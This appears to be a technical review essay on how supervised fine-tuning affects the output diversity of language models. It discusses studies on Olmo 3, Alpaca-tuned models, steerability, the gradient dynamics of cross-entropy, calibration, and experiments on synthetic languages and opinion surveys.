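The extra variety in the summaries was probably not useful. Without reasoning, the checkpoint's win rate against reference summaries fell from 97% to 56% on CNN/DailyMail and from 96% to 78% on XSum. Suppressing reasoning in the finished Think model also lowered accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on both HumanEval and MATH-Geometry. Developers therefore cannot expect to recover useful variety by turning off a reasoning model's reasoning.

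The test is limited because an empty reasoning block is unlike the responses the Think models were trained on, which included reasoning. The test also doesn't show whether training on reasoning traces caused the narrowing. Answering that would require training the same base model on the same answers with the reasoning removed.

### Does the composition of the data explain the difference?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap between the two supervised checkpoints to their training data. The Think checkpoint learned from two teachers and the Instruct checkpoint from several sources, so they advise developers who value diversity to use more teachers. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

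The Instruct result is hard to interpret mainly because that lineage's SFT starts from the supervised Think checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so the reported loss of 38% covers two rounds of SFT. The second round increased diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks.

Both rounds minimized cross-entropy on reference responses, yet one sharply reduced variety and the other partly restored it, so the loss function alone cannot determine the outcome. But the second round's examples also came from more sources, had no reasoning traces, and included calls to software tools. Any of these changes could have mattered, as could simply retraining a narrowed model on something new. The researchers acknowledge this last possibility and say that future work should vary the data directly.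 Testing whether a narrow set of teachers produces a narrow student would require experiments that change only the teacher.

The size of the reported losses also depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 throughout the main comparison. Sampling at 0.6 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to sum to 1. This exaggerates differences between a broad distribution and a concentrated one. Suppose a base model gives four one-token answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and SFT changes them to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At temperature 1, two draws differ 70% of the time before SFT and 48% after it, a loss of 31%. At temperature 0.6, they differ 64% of the time before SFT and 20% after it, a loss of 69%.

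The researchers reran the base model at its recommended settings, but not the supervised checkpoints. Their 62% figure measures what a user would see at temperature 0.6, and the loss in the underlying distribution could be considerably smaller.

### Six models fine-tuned on Alpaca

In a simpler comparison, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned each of six models with ordinary cross-entropy on Alpaca, whose responses come from text-davinci-003. Three of the six, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B, had completed only pretraining. They trained the models with QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to four bits and trains a small set of added ones. They did no preference optimization afterwards, so any change came from SFT.

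On a collection of open-ended instructions called Small Prompts, Self-BLEU, which is higher when responses overlap more, rose for all six models:

| Model | Self-BLEU before SFT | Self-BLEU after SFT | Quality before (0–5) | Quality after (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
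| Phi-4-14B | 17.6 | 46.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The one exception was Qwen-3-8B, which had already been post-trained and whose Self-BLEU fell slightly on Short Stories. Its result on Small Prompts suggests that training could still narrow its outputs. Its outputs already overlapped heavily on both sets before the Alpaca training, which brought it to roughly the same level as the other models.

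That convergence appears across the experiment. Before SFT, scores on Small Prompts ranged from 8 to 32. Afterwards, every model except Pythia scored between 44 and 47. On Short Stories, all six models finished between 22 and 25. The fine-tuning data seem to have influenced the final scores more than the starting model did, as one would expect if each model was learning to imitate the variety in that data. An experiment with several datasets of known variety would test this idea properly.

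Klypa and Cherednichenko scored these samples without first separating good responses from bad ones. Quality rose along with overlap, so some of the lost variety must have been poor writing. They also scored the models on NoveltyBench, but mainly to compare cross-entropy with alternative losses.

These results also appear to conflict with those for Olmo 3, where SFT increased lexical variety on average. The supervised Think checkpoint raised EAD, the adjusted count of different word sequences, from 0.42 to 0.55. The conflict may come from the metrics, because a base model's repetition lowers its EAD. Self-BLEU compares each response with the others, so it measures more directly whether ten attempts give ten different texts.

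### A study that found little effect

*Benchmarking linguistic diversity of large language models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) found, by contrast, that SFT had minimal impact on diversity, according to Karouzos and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how broad the SFT data are. They also found small losses in some of their own tests. The supervised Instruct checkpoint lost no more than 10% of the base model's embedding distance on TruthfulQA, both MATH sets and CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code.

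The choice of metric could also be part of the explanation. A benchmark of linguistic diversity weighs features such as vocabulary, so it could show no loss, or even a gain, for a model whose stories had all converged on the same plot. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a 62% loss is typical of SFT.

### Default collapse and lost steerability

A model with narrow outputs may still be able to give other answers when a user asks for them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether post-training also weakens this ability. The paper defines default collapse as concentration on one perspective when the prompt specifies none, and steerability as the ability to adopt a perspective on request.

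One study used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, making 12 runs per model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reference answer always came from the chosen end. The researchers applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

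With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to. Both effects appeared on topics absent from the training data and in free-form answers, where the second effect developed more slowly. DPO and RLHF produced the same two effects. Dierking and colleagues therefore attribute the damage to strong optimization toward one side, by whichever method, and not to any particular stage. They state that training pressure is not comparable between methods, so their results cannot rank SFT against DPO or RLHF.

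In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective. Llama-3.1 checkpoints whose steerability had fallen almost to zero recovered to above 90% on held-out questions after a little more SFT on questions that only required them to match answers to perspectives. They also mostly kept their trained default. Some of the recovery may have occurred because the matching questions closely resembled the steering prompts.

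These results measure something slightly different from per-prompt diversity, because the researchers recorded only which side the model gave the higher probability on each multiple-choice question. A model that gave the trained side 51% on every question would count as completely collapsed, although repeated samples would split almost evenly. The starting models also differ from those in the Olmo 3 study, since GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained. Every reference answer in a run came from the same side, so a one-sided default matches the data. The loss of steerability is more worrying, because nothing in the training data required it.

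The table below shows what the studies found at each stage. The Olmo 3 figures are percentages of the base model's embedding distance.

| Study | Models | SFT data | Change at SFT | Change at later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | Highly rated samples (text-davinci-002) | Collapse on two random-number prompts | RLHF model did not settle on 97 |
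| Kirk and colleagues | Supervised-only and RLHF models | Human summaries; responses by text-davinci-003 | No base model for comparison | Substantial fall with RLHF |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 2.3 million traces from two teachers | −62 | DPO −4, reinforcement learning +4 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 2.2 million examples from several sources, after Think's SFT | −38 over both rounds | DPO −23, reinforcement learning −5 |
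| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 RL-Zero, 7B | None | No SFT | Reinforcement learning −7 |
| Klypa and Cherednichenko | OLMo-2-13B, Small Prompts | Alpaca | Self-BLEU 13.9 to 45.0 (narrower) | No later stage |
| Klypa and Cherednichenko | Qwen-3-8B, Short Stories | Alpaca, after earlier post-training | Self-BLEU 24.9 to 22.3 (slightly broader) | No later stage |
| Dierking and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 | One-sided answers to value questions | Trained side dominates; steerability falls | Same effects in separate DPO and RLHF runs |

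## How training on a single reference response moves probability

The arithmetic of a single training step helps explain how the same loss could have opposite effects on output variety in the two rounds of SFT behind Olmo 3 Instruct.

### One training step

Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $\pi_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the reference token is $r$, the loss at this position is

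$$L = -\log \pi_r = -z_r + \log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k=r],$$

where the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative. With a step of size $\eta$, the reference token's logit rises by $\eta(1-\pi_r)$, and every other token's logit falls by $\eta$ times that token's own probability. The falls add up to the rise.

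In an example from Li and colleagues, four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the reference. A step of size 1 changes their logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Li and colleagues describe this as flows into the third token of 0.4 from the first, 0.3 from the second and 0.1 from the fourth. (Their paper misprints the first flow as going to the fourth token.) Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit's change, then rescaled so that all four sum to 1.

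| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (reference) | Token 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| After 1 step | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.26 |
| After 2 steps | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| After 10 steps | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step hardly lowers the entropy. A step half as large would have raised it to 1.31, because the reference started out less likely than two of the alternatives. In this example, the narrowing comes from repeating the step.

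### Every alternative falls, and nothing stops the fall

Li and colleagues criticize the loss for pushing down good alternatives along with bad ones. In their example, "I like coffee", training with "coffee" as the reference lowers the logit of "tea", which would have made just as much sense. It lowers "tea" more than it lowers a nonsensical word, because each logit falls in proportion to the token's probability.

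The alternatives therefore become closer in probability. In the table, token 1 starts out four times as likely as token 4, but after ten steps it is only 1.8 times as likely. If token 1 was a sensible alternative and token 4 a mistake, the sensible token now has less of an advantage. Raising the sampling temperature later would make both more likely, but in more equal proportions than in the original model. This calculation lets the four logits move independently, which they can't do in a real network, so it shows a tendency of the loss and not a measured effect.

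Li and colleagues also criticize the transfer for having no natural stopping point. The steps shrink as the reference's probability approaches 1, but they never reach zero. In the example, the probability takes about 75 steps to reach 0.99. They argue that this matters more in SFT, where data are limited, than in pretraining, where data are vast. Their own loss, GEM, is designed to stop the transfer earlier. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that actual SFT runs don't converge fully, because they use few updates and optimization is noisy.

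### A second reference changes the resting point

Training converges to certainty only because the context has a single reference token. Suppose the dataset contains the same context twice, followed once by token 3 and once by token 1. The average of the two gradients changes the logits by +0.1, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.1, so both reference tokens gain probability. With continued training, their probabilities settle at 0.5 each, giving an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2.

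In general, each logit changes by $\eta(q_k - \pi_k)$, where $q_k$ is the frequency with which token $k$ follows the context in the data. The logits stop changing when the model's probabilities equal those frequencies. Thrampoulidis proved a version of this in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) for a simplified model in which only the final layer is trained. If the data meet certain conditions, which are easier to satisfy with more parameters, gradient descent reproduces the relative frequencies of the tokens that follow each context. The probabilities of tokens that never follow a context approach zero only as the weights grow without limit, because softmax cannot output an exact zero.

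Thrampoulidis considers it practically impossible for every context in a language-modeling dataset to have only one next token, since large corpora repeat contexts with different continuations. SFT data come much closer to having one next token per context, because the context includes the whole prompt and the response so far, and most prompts have one reference. Adding another reference gives the model a second option only where the two diverge. If one lighthouse story begins "The keeper" and the other "The storm", the model learns to divide its probability between "keeper" and "storm", but after either word it again has only one continuation to imitate.

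Training on a single reference response would almost inevitably narrow a model's outputs if the model learned each context separately, but with enough data, generalization across similar prompts may remove this effect.

### Why the effect reaches unseen prompts

All contexts share the same parameters, so a step that changes the probabilities in one context also changes them in others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approximate the effect of one small step on context $x$ and reference $y$ as

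$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y).$$

Here $G$ is the gradient derived above, at the training context $x$. $K$ measures how similarly the logits at $x$ and $x'$ depend on the parameters, and $A$ converts changes in the logits at $x'$ into changes in log-probability. If $K$ is close to zero, training on $x$ leaves the predictions at $x'$ almost unchanged. If the two contexts are similar enough, the tokens that gain probability at $x$ also tend to gain it at $x'$. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that in Ren and Sutherland's tests, the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning.

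Across a dataset, the features that many references share should spread most to other prompts. A hundred references on different subjects push the model toward different nouns, but if they all open with "Certainly", use bulleted lists and stop after about 200 words, their pushes toward that opening, layout and length add up.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, showed how much of this learning is independent of the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset with the instructions deleted. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned model 43% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model. The fine-tuned model apparently learned what a response should look like in general, and relied on pretraining to match it to the request.

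A few fixed rules had a large effect. Hewitt and colleagues combined the base model's probabilities with those of a hand-written program that gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalized repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words by the same amounts in every context. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. Kung and Peng (2023) had already found in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* that models trained on task definitions stripped of everything except the permitted outputs did about as well as models trained on the full definitions.

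However, the style of the training data does not spread to every prompt. Models that Hewitt and colleagues trained only on poetry still wrote ordinary recipes on request, and used the poetic style only for instructions similar to those in the training data. This agrees with the formula, in which the influence depends on how similar the contexts are. The experiments show that behavior spreads to unseen prompts, but they do not test whether variety falls there, because Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable next token.

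Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how much variety aligned models lose, and where in the response they lose it, in *LLM Probability Concentration*. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was typically two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models. At the beginning of a response the difference could be tenfold, with a branching factor of 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one.

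Most of these aligned models had gone through preference optimization as well as SFT. In a story-writing test that separated the stages, the branching factor fell by 42% at SFT and 21% at DPO for OLMo-2 7B, and by 15% and 26% for the 13B model. In another pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then lowered it slightly more, to 2.17. SFT can account for much of the concentration, but its share varies with the model and the recipe.

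A narrow opening may also narrow the rest of the response. Yang and colleagues had a base model, Llama-3-70B, write most of each response, and let a small aligned model supply a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model already contained narrow continuations, and that alignment mainly steers it toward the words that lead to them. Part of the fall may come from the method itself, because the small model chooses the word at the points where the base model has several options.

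### Overfitting to frequent patterns, or forgetting the alternatives

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to two processes, which they call ignorance and forgetting. Suppose 90% of the references for one kind of prompt open with a definition and 10% with an anecdote, while the base model also sometimes opened with a question. If the fine-tuned model uses anecdotes only 2% of the time, it has overfitted to the frequent pattern and ignored the rare one. If it stops opening with questions, it has forgotten an alternative it learned in pretraining.

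Cross-entropy directly encourages the model to forget only the question openings, since no reference starts with a question. At the loss's minimum, the anecdotes would keep their 10%, so their decline to 2% must come from something else, such as a small dataset or a run too short to learn rare patterns.

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested their explanation indirectly, by changing the loss. They used focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, to help the model learn rare patterns, and GEM to reduce forgetting. They then combined the two in a new loss, TOFU. On the Small Prompts set, ordinary cross-entropy training had raised OLMo-2-13B's Self-BLEU from 13.9 to 45.0. Self-BLEU rose only to 29.0 with focal loss, 27.0 with GEM and 21.3 with TOFU. They conclude that neglect of rare patterns and forgetting both contribute to the loss of diversity.

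The results are compatible with that conclusion, but they don't separate the two processes well, because focal loss and GEM could each reduce both problems. Focal loss also weakens the push toward certainty once the reference is likely, which protects alternatives learned in pretraining. According to Klypa and Cherednichenko's own analysis, GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy on a sharpened version of the model's distribution. If training converged, the unsharpened distribution would give rare patterns more probability than their share of the data.

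A more direct test would fine-tune a model on a dataset that contains several patterns in known proportions. The evaluator would check whether the model reproduces those proportions on new prompts, and measure how much probability it still gives to good responses sampled from the base model. If the model used the rare patterns less often than they appear in the dataset, that would indicate overfitting. If it gave the sampled responses less probability than the base model did, that would indicate forgetting.

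A model that "forgets" an alternative may have lost it completely, or may just give it too little probability for it to appear in ordinary sampling. Olmo 3 recovered some variety in its second round of SFT, which fits the second interpretation, although the model may have learned some of that variety from the new data.

### Small changes compound over a response

Small changes in token probabilities can greatly change the distribution of complete responses. Suppose a response contains 50 points where either of two continuations would work equally well. If the model picks the more likely continuation with probability 0.90 at each point, it does so at all 50 points in 0.5% of responses. Raising the probability to 0.95 increases that share to 7.7%, about fifteen times as much. If the choices are independent, the effective number of responses falls from about 20,000 to about 150.

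In a real response, choices depend on each other, and some matter more than others. Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor tends to fall as a response goes on, even in base models. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. So part of the concentration of probability late in a response is a general effect of a model conditioning on its own text.

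*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how these token-level probabilities limit variety. It defines validity as the total probability of acceptable responses, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable responses, calculated from entropy, divided by the number that exist. A model is order-calibrated if it ranks every valid next token above every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of acceptable responses that continue from it.

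The theorem on shape assumes that valid tokens rank first and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If every position has two valid tokens, the model can give them 95% of the probability only if each token is at most 0.22 times as likely as the one ranked above it. The preferred token then has at least 82% of the valid probability, although the other is just as good. Ten such positions allow 1,024 valid responses, but the effective number is at most 116. In general, the upper limit on diversity falls exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice. Raising the temperature makes the valid tokens more equally likely but also gives more probability to invalid ones.

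Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on tasks for which they could list every valid answer. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct generated random digits, keeping validity high reduced diversity more for four-digit sequences than for two-digit ones. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named a random US state, a cutoff rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were, achieved full validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the usual cutoff rules failed because they did not place the cutoff where the valid tokens ended.

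In story writing, Qwen3.5-35B sometimes ranked tokens that led to good stories below tokens that produced errors. The researchers forced the model to continue from different next tokens, completed each story with the most probable tokens, and had a judge model score the results. After the opening word "In", the token "Darth" ranked 35,007th but led to a story with a perfect score, set in Darth Vader's castle. The token "eeded" ranked 208th and produced the misspelling "Ineeded". Any cutoff low enough to include "Darth" would also include "eeded". The scores are approximate, since the judge agreed with human ratings only 81% of the time.

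Experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that the models still had useful openings available but gave them low probability. When the researchers restricted the first two tokens to ones that the judge considered valid, average embedding distance reached 0.40. The best result that kept at least 80% of responses valid was 0.33 with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and 0.25 with no filtering. Scores varied widely between tests.

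Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that a related problem, the mismatch between the entropy of a model's own text and its loss on human text, also shrinks very slowly as models grow. All current methods for correcting this mismatch reduce diversity, although the paper offers theoretical evidence that the trade-off is avoidable.

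Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not establish which stage of training causes poor calibration, but suggest that pretraining, instruction tuning, preference optimization and safety training may each contribute. Repeated cross-entropy steps on one reference would produce a similar distribution, with one token much more probable than the alternatives, which have similar probabilities to one another. To measure how much SFT contributes to poor calibration, researchers would need to run the same calibration tests on a base model and on a checkpoint trained from it with only SFT.

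## Whether cross-entropy training narrows outputs when data are plentiful

In theory, SFT with enough data should not make a model narrower than the source of its references. Cross-entropy training minimizes the forward KL divergence, so the model with the lowest possible loss gives every response the same probability as the source does. If a thousand people each wrote one lighthouse story in answer to a slightly different request, that model would write stories as varied as theirs.

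### What the argument assumes

The argument concerns the average loss over everything the source could produce, whereas a training run minimizes the average over the examples it has. Skobelev and colleagues calculate how much this matters for the simplest possible learner, which keeps a separate table of counts for each context. If the source has $N$ effective choices in a context and the learner sees $n$ independent samples of them, the expected collision ratio is

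$$1 + \frac{N-1}{n}.$$

With 20 effective choices and one sample, the ratio is 20, because the learner can only repeat its single example. The learner needs 190 samples of the same context to bring the ratio down to 1.1. The counts don't favor any answer on average, but each table of counts is lopsided. Six samples of three equally likely answers might come out as 4, 1 and 1, and the learner then repeats that imbalance when it generates answers.

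Most contexts in SFT data occur only once, so a model can learn variety only if different prompts share structure. It can learn a distribution over openings from two thousand requests for short stories, but only one riddle from the only request for a Latin riddle. Variety therefore depends on how many examples are relevant to a context, and a large dataset of unrelated prompts may contain very few for each. Skobelev and colleagues warn that no such count can simply replace $n$ in the formula for a neural network, whose contexts share parameters.

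The source must also be varied, since a model that copies a narrow teacher perfectly will be just as narrow. The model also needs enough capacity to represent the target. Mathematically, a model without that capacity should tend to spread its probability too widely rather than fall back on a few common responses.

### A model that cannot fit its data spreads out

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that forward KL makes such a model's predictions broader than the target's. The proof uses the gradient of the loss. Multiplying all the logits $z_k$ by a factor slightly above 1 changes the loss in one context at the rate $\sum_k(\pi_k - q_k)z_k$, where $\pi$ is the model's next-token distribution and $q$ the target's. At a minimum, this rate must average zero over the training contexts, or rescaling the logits would lower the loss. Since $z_k$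 and $\log \pi_k$ differ only by a constant that cancels, it follows that

$$\bar{H}(\pi) = \bar{H}(q) + \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where the bars denote averages over contexts. The right-hand side is the average cross-entropy, so the model's entropy equals its training loss. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two contexts, one always followed by "keeper" and the other always by "storm". The best it can do is give each word a probability of 0.5 in both, so its entropy is 0.69, although the target's is zero.

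Zucchet and Linderman checked the result on OLMo 2 models of several sizes, before and after SFT. Entropy closely matched cross-entropy on the data each model had last trained on, and the same was true of the Pythia models after pretraining. They conclude that pretrained models tend to assign some probability to text outside the data distribution, and are not overconfident in the most likely tokens. SFT lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, which Zucchet and Linderman attribute to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data.

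The result applies to the training examples, so it doesn't rule out memorization. A model that has memorized its references has almost no loss and almost no entropy, so the two still match. On new prompts from the same source, its loss would be much higher than its entropy. A quick check for someone running SFT is to compare loss and entropy on held-out references. Entropy far below the loss suggests that the model has become overconfident. If both are low and roughly equal, the references probably vary little.

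### Variance, bias and alignment

Limited data can push a model in either direction, and Skobelev and colleagues separate the causes. Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample from the source. In any one context, the average of the fitted distributions differs from the target $p$ by a bias $b$. The expected collision ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{V + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)},$$

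where $C(p)$ is the target's collision probability and $V$ is the variance of each token's probability across the runs, added up over tokens. If half the runs strongly favor "keeper" and the other half "storm", their average looks balanced, but each run is narrow, and $V$ measures this. For the table of counts, the bias is zero and variance accounts for all of the inflation.

The squared bias $\|b\|^2$ can't be negative either. The last term, called target–bias alignment, is positive when the average fit gives the target's likely tokens too much probability and negative when it gives them too little. In the invented example below, four tokens have target probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

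| Average of the fitted distributions | Squared bias | Alignment | Ratio if all runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.055 | +0.07 | 1.42 |

If the runs that make up the flat average differed enough for $V$ to reach 0.08, the expected ratio would be 1.10. A typical run would then be narrower than the target, even though the average of all the runs is broader.

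Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency toward either collapse or over-dispersion. The formula alone is weak support for this, because it is an identity that holds for any fitting method, including DPO. The two bias terms always occur together, and their sum is the collision probability of the average fit minus that of the target. So a model trained on limited data will be narrower than its source in expectation unless the average fit is broader than the source. This may happen when a short run leaves much of a diffuse starting distribution in place.

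### How much the bound guarantees

To show what happens as the fit improves, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $q$ is now the model's distribution. Because collision is an average over pairs of responses, it can't differ between two sources by more than the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, and the divergence for pairs is twice that for single responses. As the KL approaches zero, the model's diversity must approach the target's.

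The guarantee is weak for a varied target, though, unless the fit is extremely close. A target with 20 effective responses has a collision probability of 0.05. If the KL is 0.01, the model's collision probability could be as high as 0.15, equivalent to only 6.7 effective responses. Guaranteeing at least 18 effective responses requires a KL of no more than about 0.00003.

The bound guarantees nothing for long responses, because the KL of a response is the sum of the KLs at its tokens. At 0.01 per token, the KL of a 100-token response is 1, and the bound then allows two probabilities to differ by as much as 1, the largest difference possible. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not estimate the KL for the programs in their coding experiment.

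The actual error is often much smaller than such bounds allow. The same paper also proves a sharper bound for single tokens, based on the squared differences between the two distributions. Across 150,000 contexts in its synthetic experiment, the median error was 14% of the sharper bound, although the largest was 98%. Only experiments can show how much data a model needs to get close to the limit that the theory describes.

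### Synthetic languages with one continuation per context

Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages, so they knew the exact probability of every next token. For each language, they trained 100 small GPT models at each of 100 dataset sizes, 20,000 models in all.

The first language has 1,024 tokens, and a fixed random formula sets the next token's probabilities from the previous 16 tokens. The models started from random weights and were large enough to represent the formula exactly. With the smallest dataset, 32,000 sequences, their outputs were more varied than the language. With most of the larger datasets, their outputs were less varied than the language, and adding more data then brought the variation closer to the language's own.

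A stretch of 16 tokens almost never repeats in this language, so nearly every context in the data has only one continuation, even though the language has a median of 177 effective choices. A table of counts would miss this variety, but a neural network can learn it because the same formula governs every context. Natural language is much less regular, so the experiment shows that a network can learn variety from single continuations, but not how much instruction data that would take.

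For the second language, the researchers first trained each model to put most of its probability on 32 common tokens, to imitate a model that is already narrow before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the expected collision ratio was 4.5. The variance term contributed 3.9 of this, more than the ratio's entire excess over 1, so the runs had mostly settled on different tokens. Without that term, the ratio would be about 0.6. The average of the 100 models' predictions was therefore broader than the language, even though a typical model was far too narrow.

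The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never accounted for more than 31% of the gap. Chance differences between runs therefore narrowed these models more than the concentrated start did. The two settings also differ in language and model size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting distribution.

### Three opinion surveys

Skobelev and colleagues' main test on human data used 376 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), 53 from the World Values Survey (WVS) and 44 from the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a demographic group, such as people of a certain age, sex and education in one region, then asked a question with lettered options. The reference answer was the letter one real respondent had chosen. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on amounts of data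 ranging from 8 examples to the full set, which for the GSS was 4.7 million examples.

The table gives the median collision ratio across combinations of question and group before fine-tuning, at the dataset size where it is highest, and after fine-tuning on all the data.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11, 1.95, 1.00 | 2.42, 1.92, 1.00 | 2.05, 1.95, 0.99 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28, 2.19, 1.01 | 2.92, 2.72, 1.01 | 2.53, 2.43, 1.01 |
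| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61, 1.18, 1.00 | 2.02, 1.76, 1.01 | 1.77, 1.97, 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99, 2.22, 0.99 | 1.04, 1.39, 1.02 | 1.10, 1.34, 1.01 |

Three of the four models started at medians between 1.6 and 2.9, far narrower than the people they were imitating. Ordinary cross-entropy training restored variety in these models, and beyond roughly 3,000 examples all four came within 10% of 1 on every survey.

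The effective number did not change steadily as the datasets grew. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level, but fine-tuning on small datasets lowered its effective number on the GSS to 2.22, less than half the human figure, before larger datasets brought it back up. Qwen3.5-4B also became somewhat narrower on the ANES before it recovered. A team that fine-tunes on a few hundred examples could therefore stop at the point where SFT has made its model worse.

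Since the ratio can be 1 even when the answers differ, the researchers also measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the respondents'. The median distances fell from 0.32–0.76 before fine-tuning to 0.06–0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data. These comparisons included respondents from the training set. When the researchers kept only people whose answers were not used in training or validation, the final distances were 0.19–0.28 and the median collision ratios were 1.03–1.08. Part of the larger distance must be sampling noise, because many of these comparisons use only a handful of answers.

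The result may extend only partly to ordinary instruction data. Three thousand examples cover only a fraction of the 18,270 combinations of question and group in the GSS evaluation, so the models must have learned a good deal from other groups' answers, which is the sharing of structure the argument requires. But 3,000 examples provide about 8 answers to each GSS question, 57 to each WVS question and 68 to each ANES question, while an instruction dataset usually has one answer per question. The evaluation also used the same questions as the training, and each response was a single letter from a short list, so errors could not accumulate within a response as they can in a 700-word story.

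### Accepted programs from CodeNet

Programs are a harder case because they are much longer than survey answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on accepted Python solutions from CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest submissions. They drew 32 programs per problem before and after training and compared their syntax trees. The collision ratios below are medians over problems that each model could be scored on both before and after training.

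| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Programs that parse, before | Programs that parse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

The result for gemma-3-4b-it is the most persuasive, since nearly all of its programs parsed at both stages and its structural variety rose to slightly above the human level. gemma-2-2b-it had almost no shortfall in variety to correct. The starting figures for the Qwen models are less reliable. By default, Qwen3.5-4B reasons before it answers, so the 1,024-token limit may have cut off many of its programs.

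CodeNet also has many responses to each prompt, with nearly 1.8 million accepted Python submissions for about 3,100 problems, or almost 600 per problem. Some are revisions by the same author, so the human solutions look more alike than independent ones would. The results on the surveys and CodeNet show that SFT can reproduce variety when the training data contain many responses to each prompt. The only evidence here that it can learn variety from one response per prompt comes from the synthetic language.

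### Do pretrained models match their own training data?

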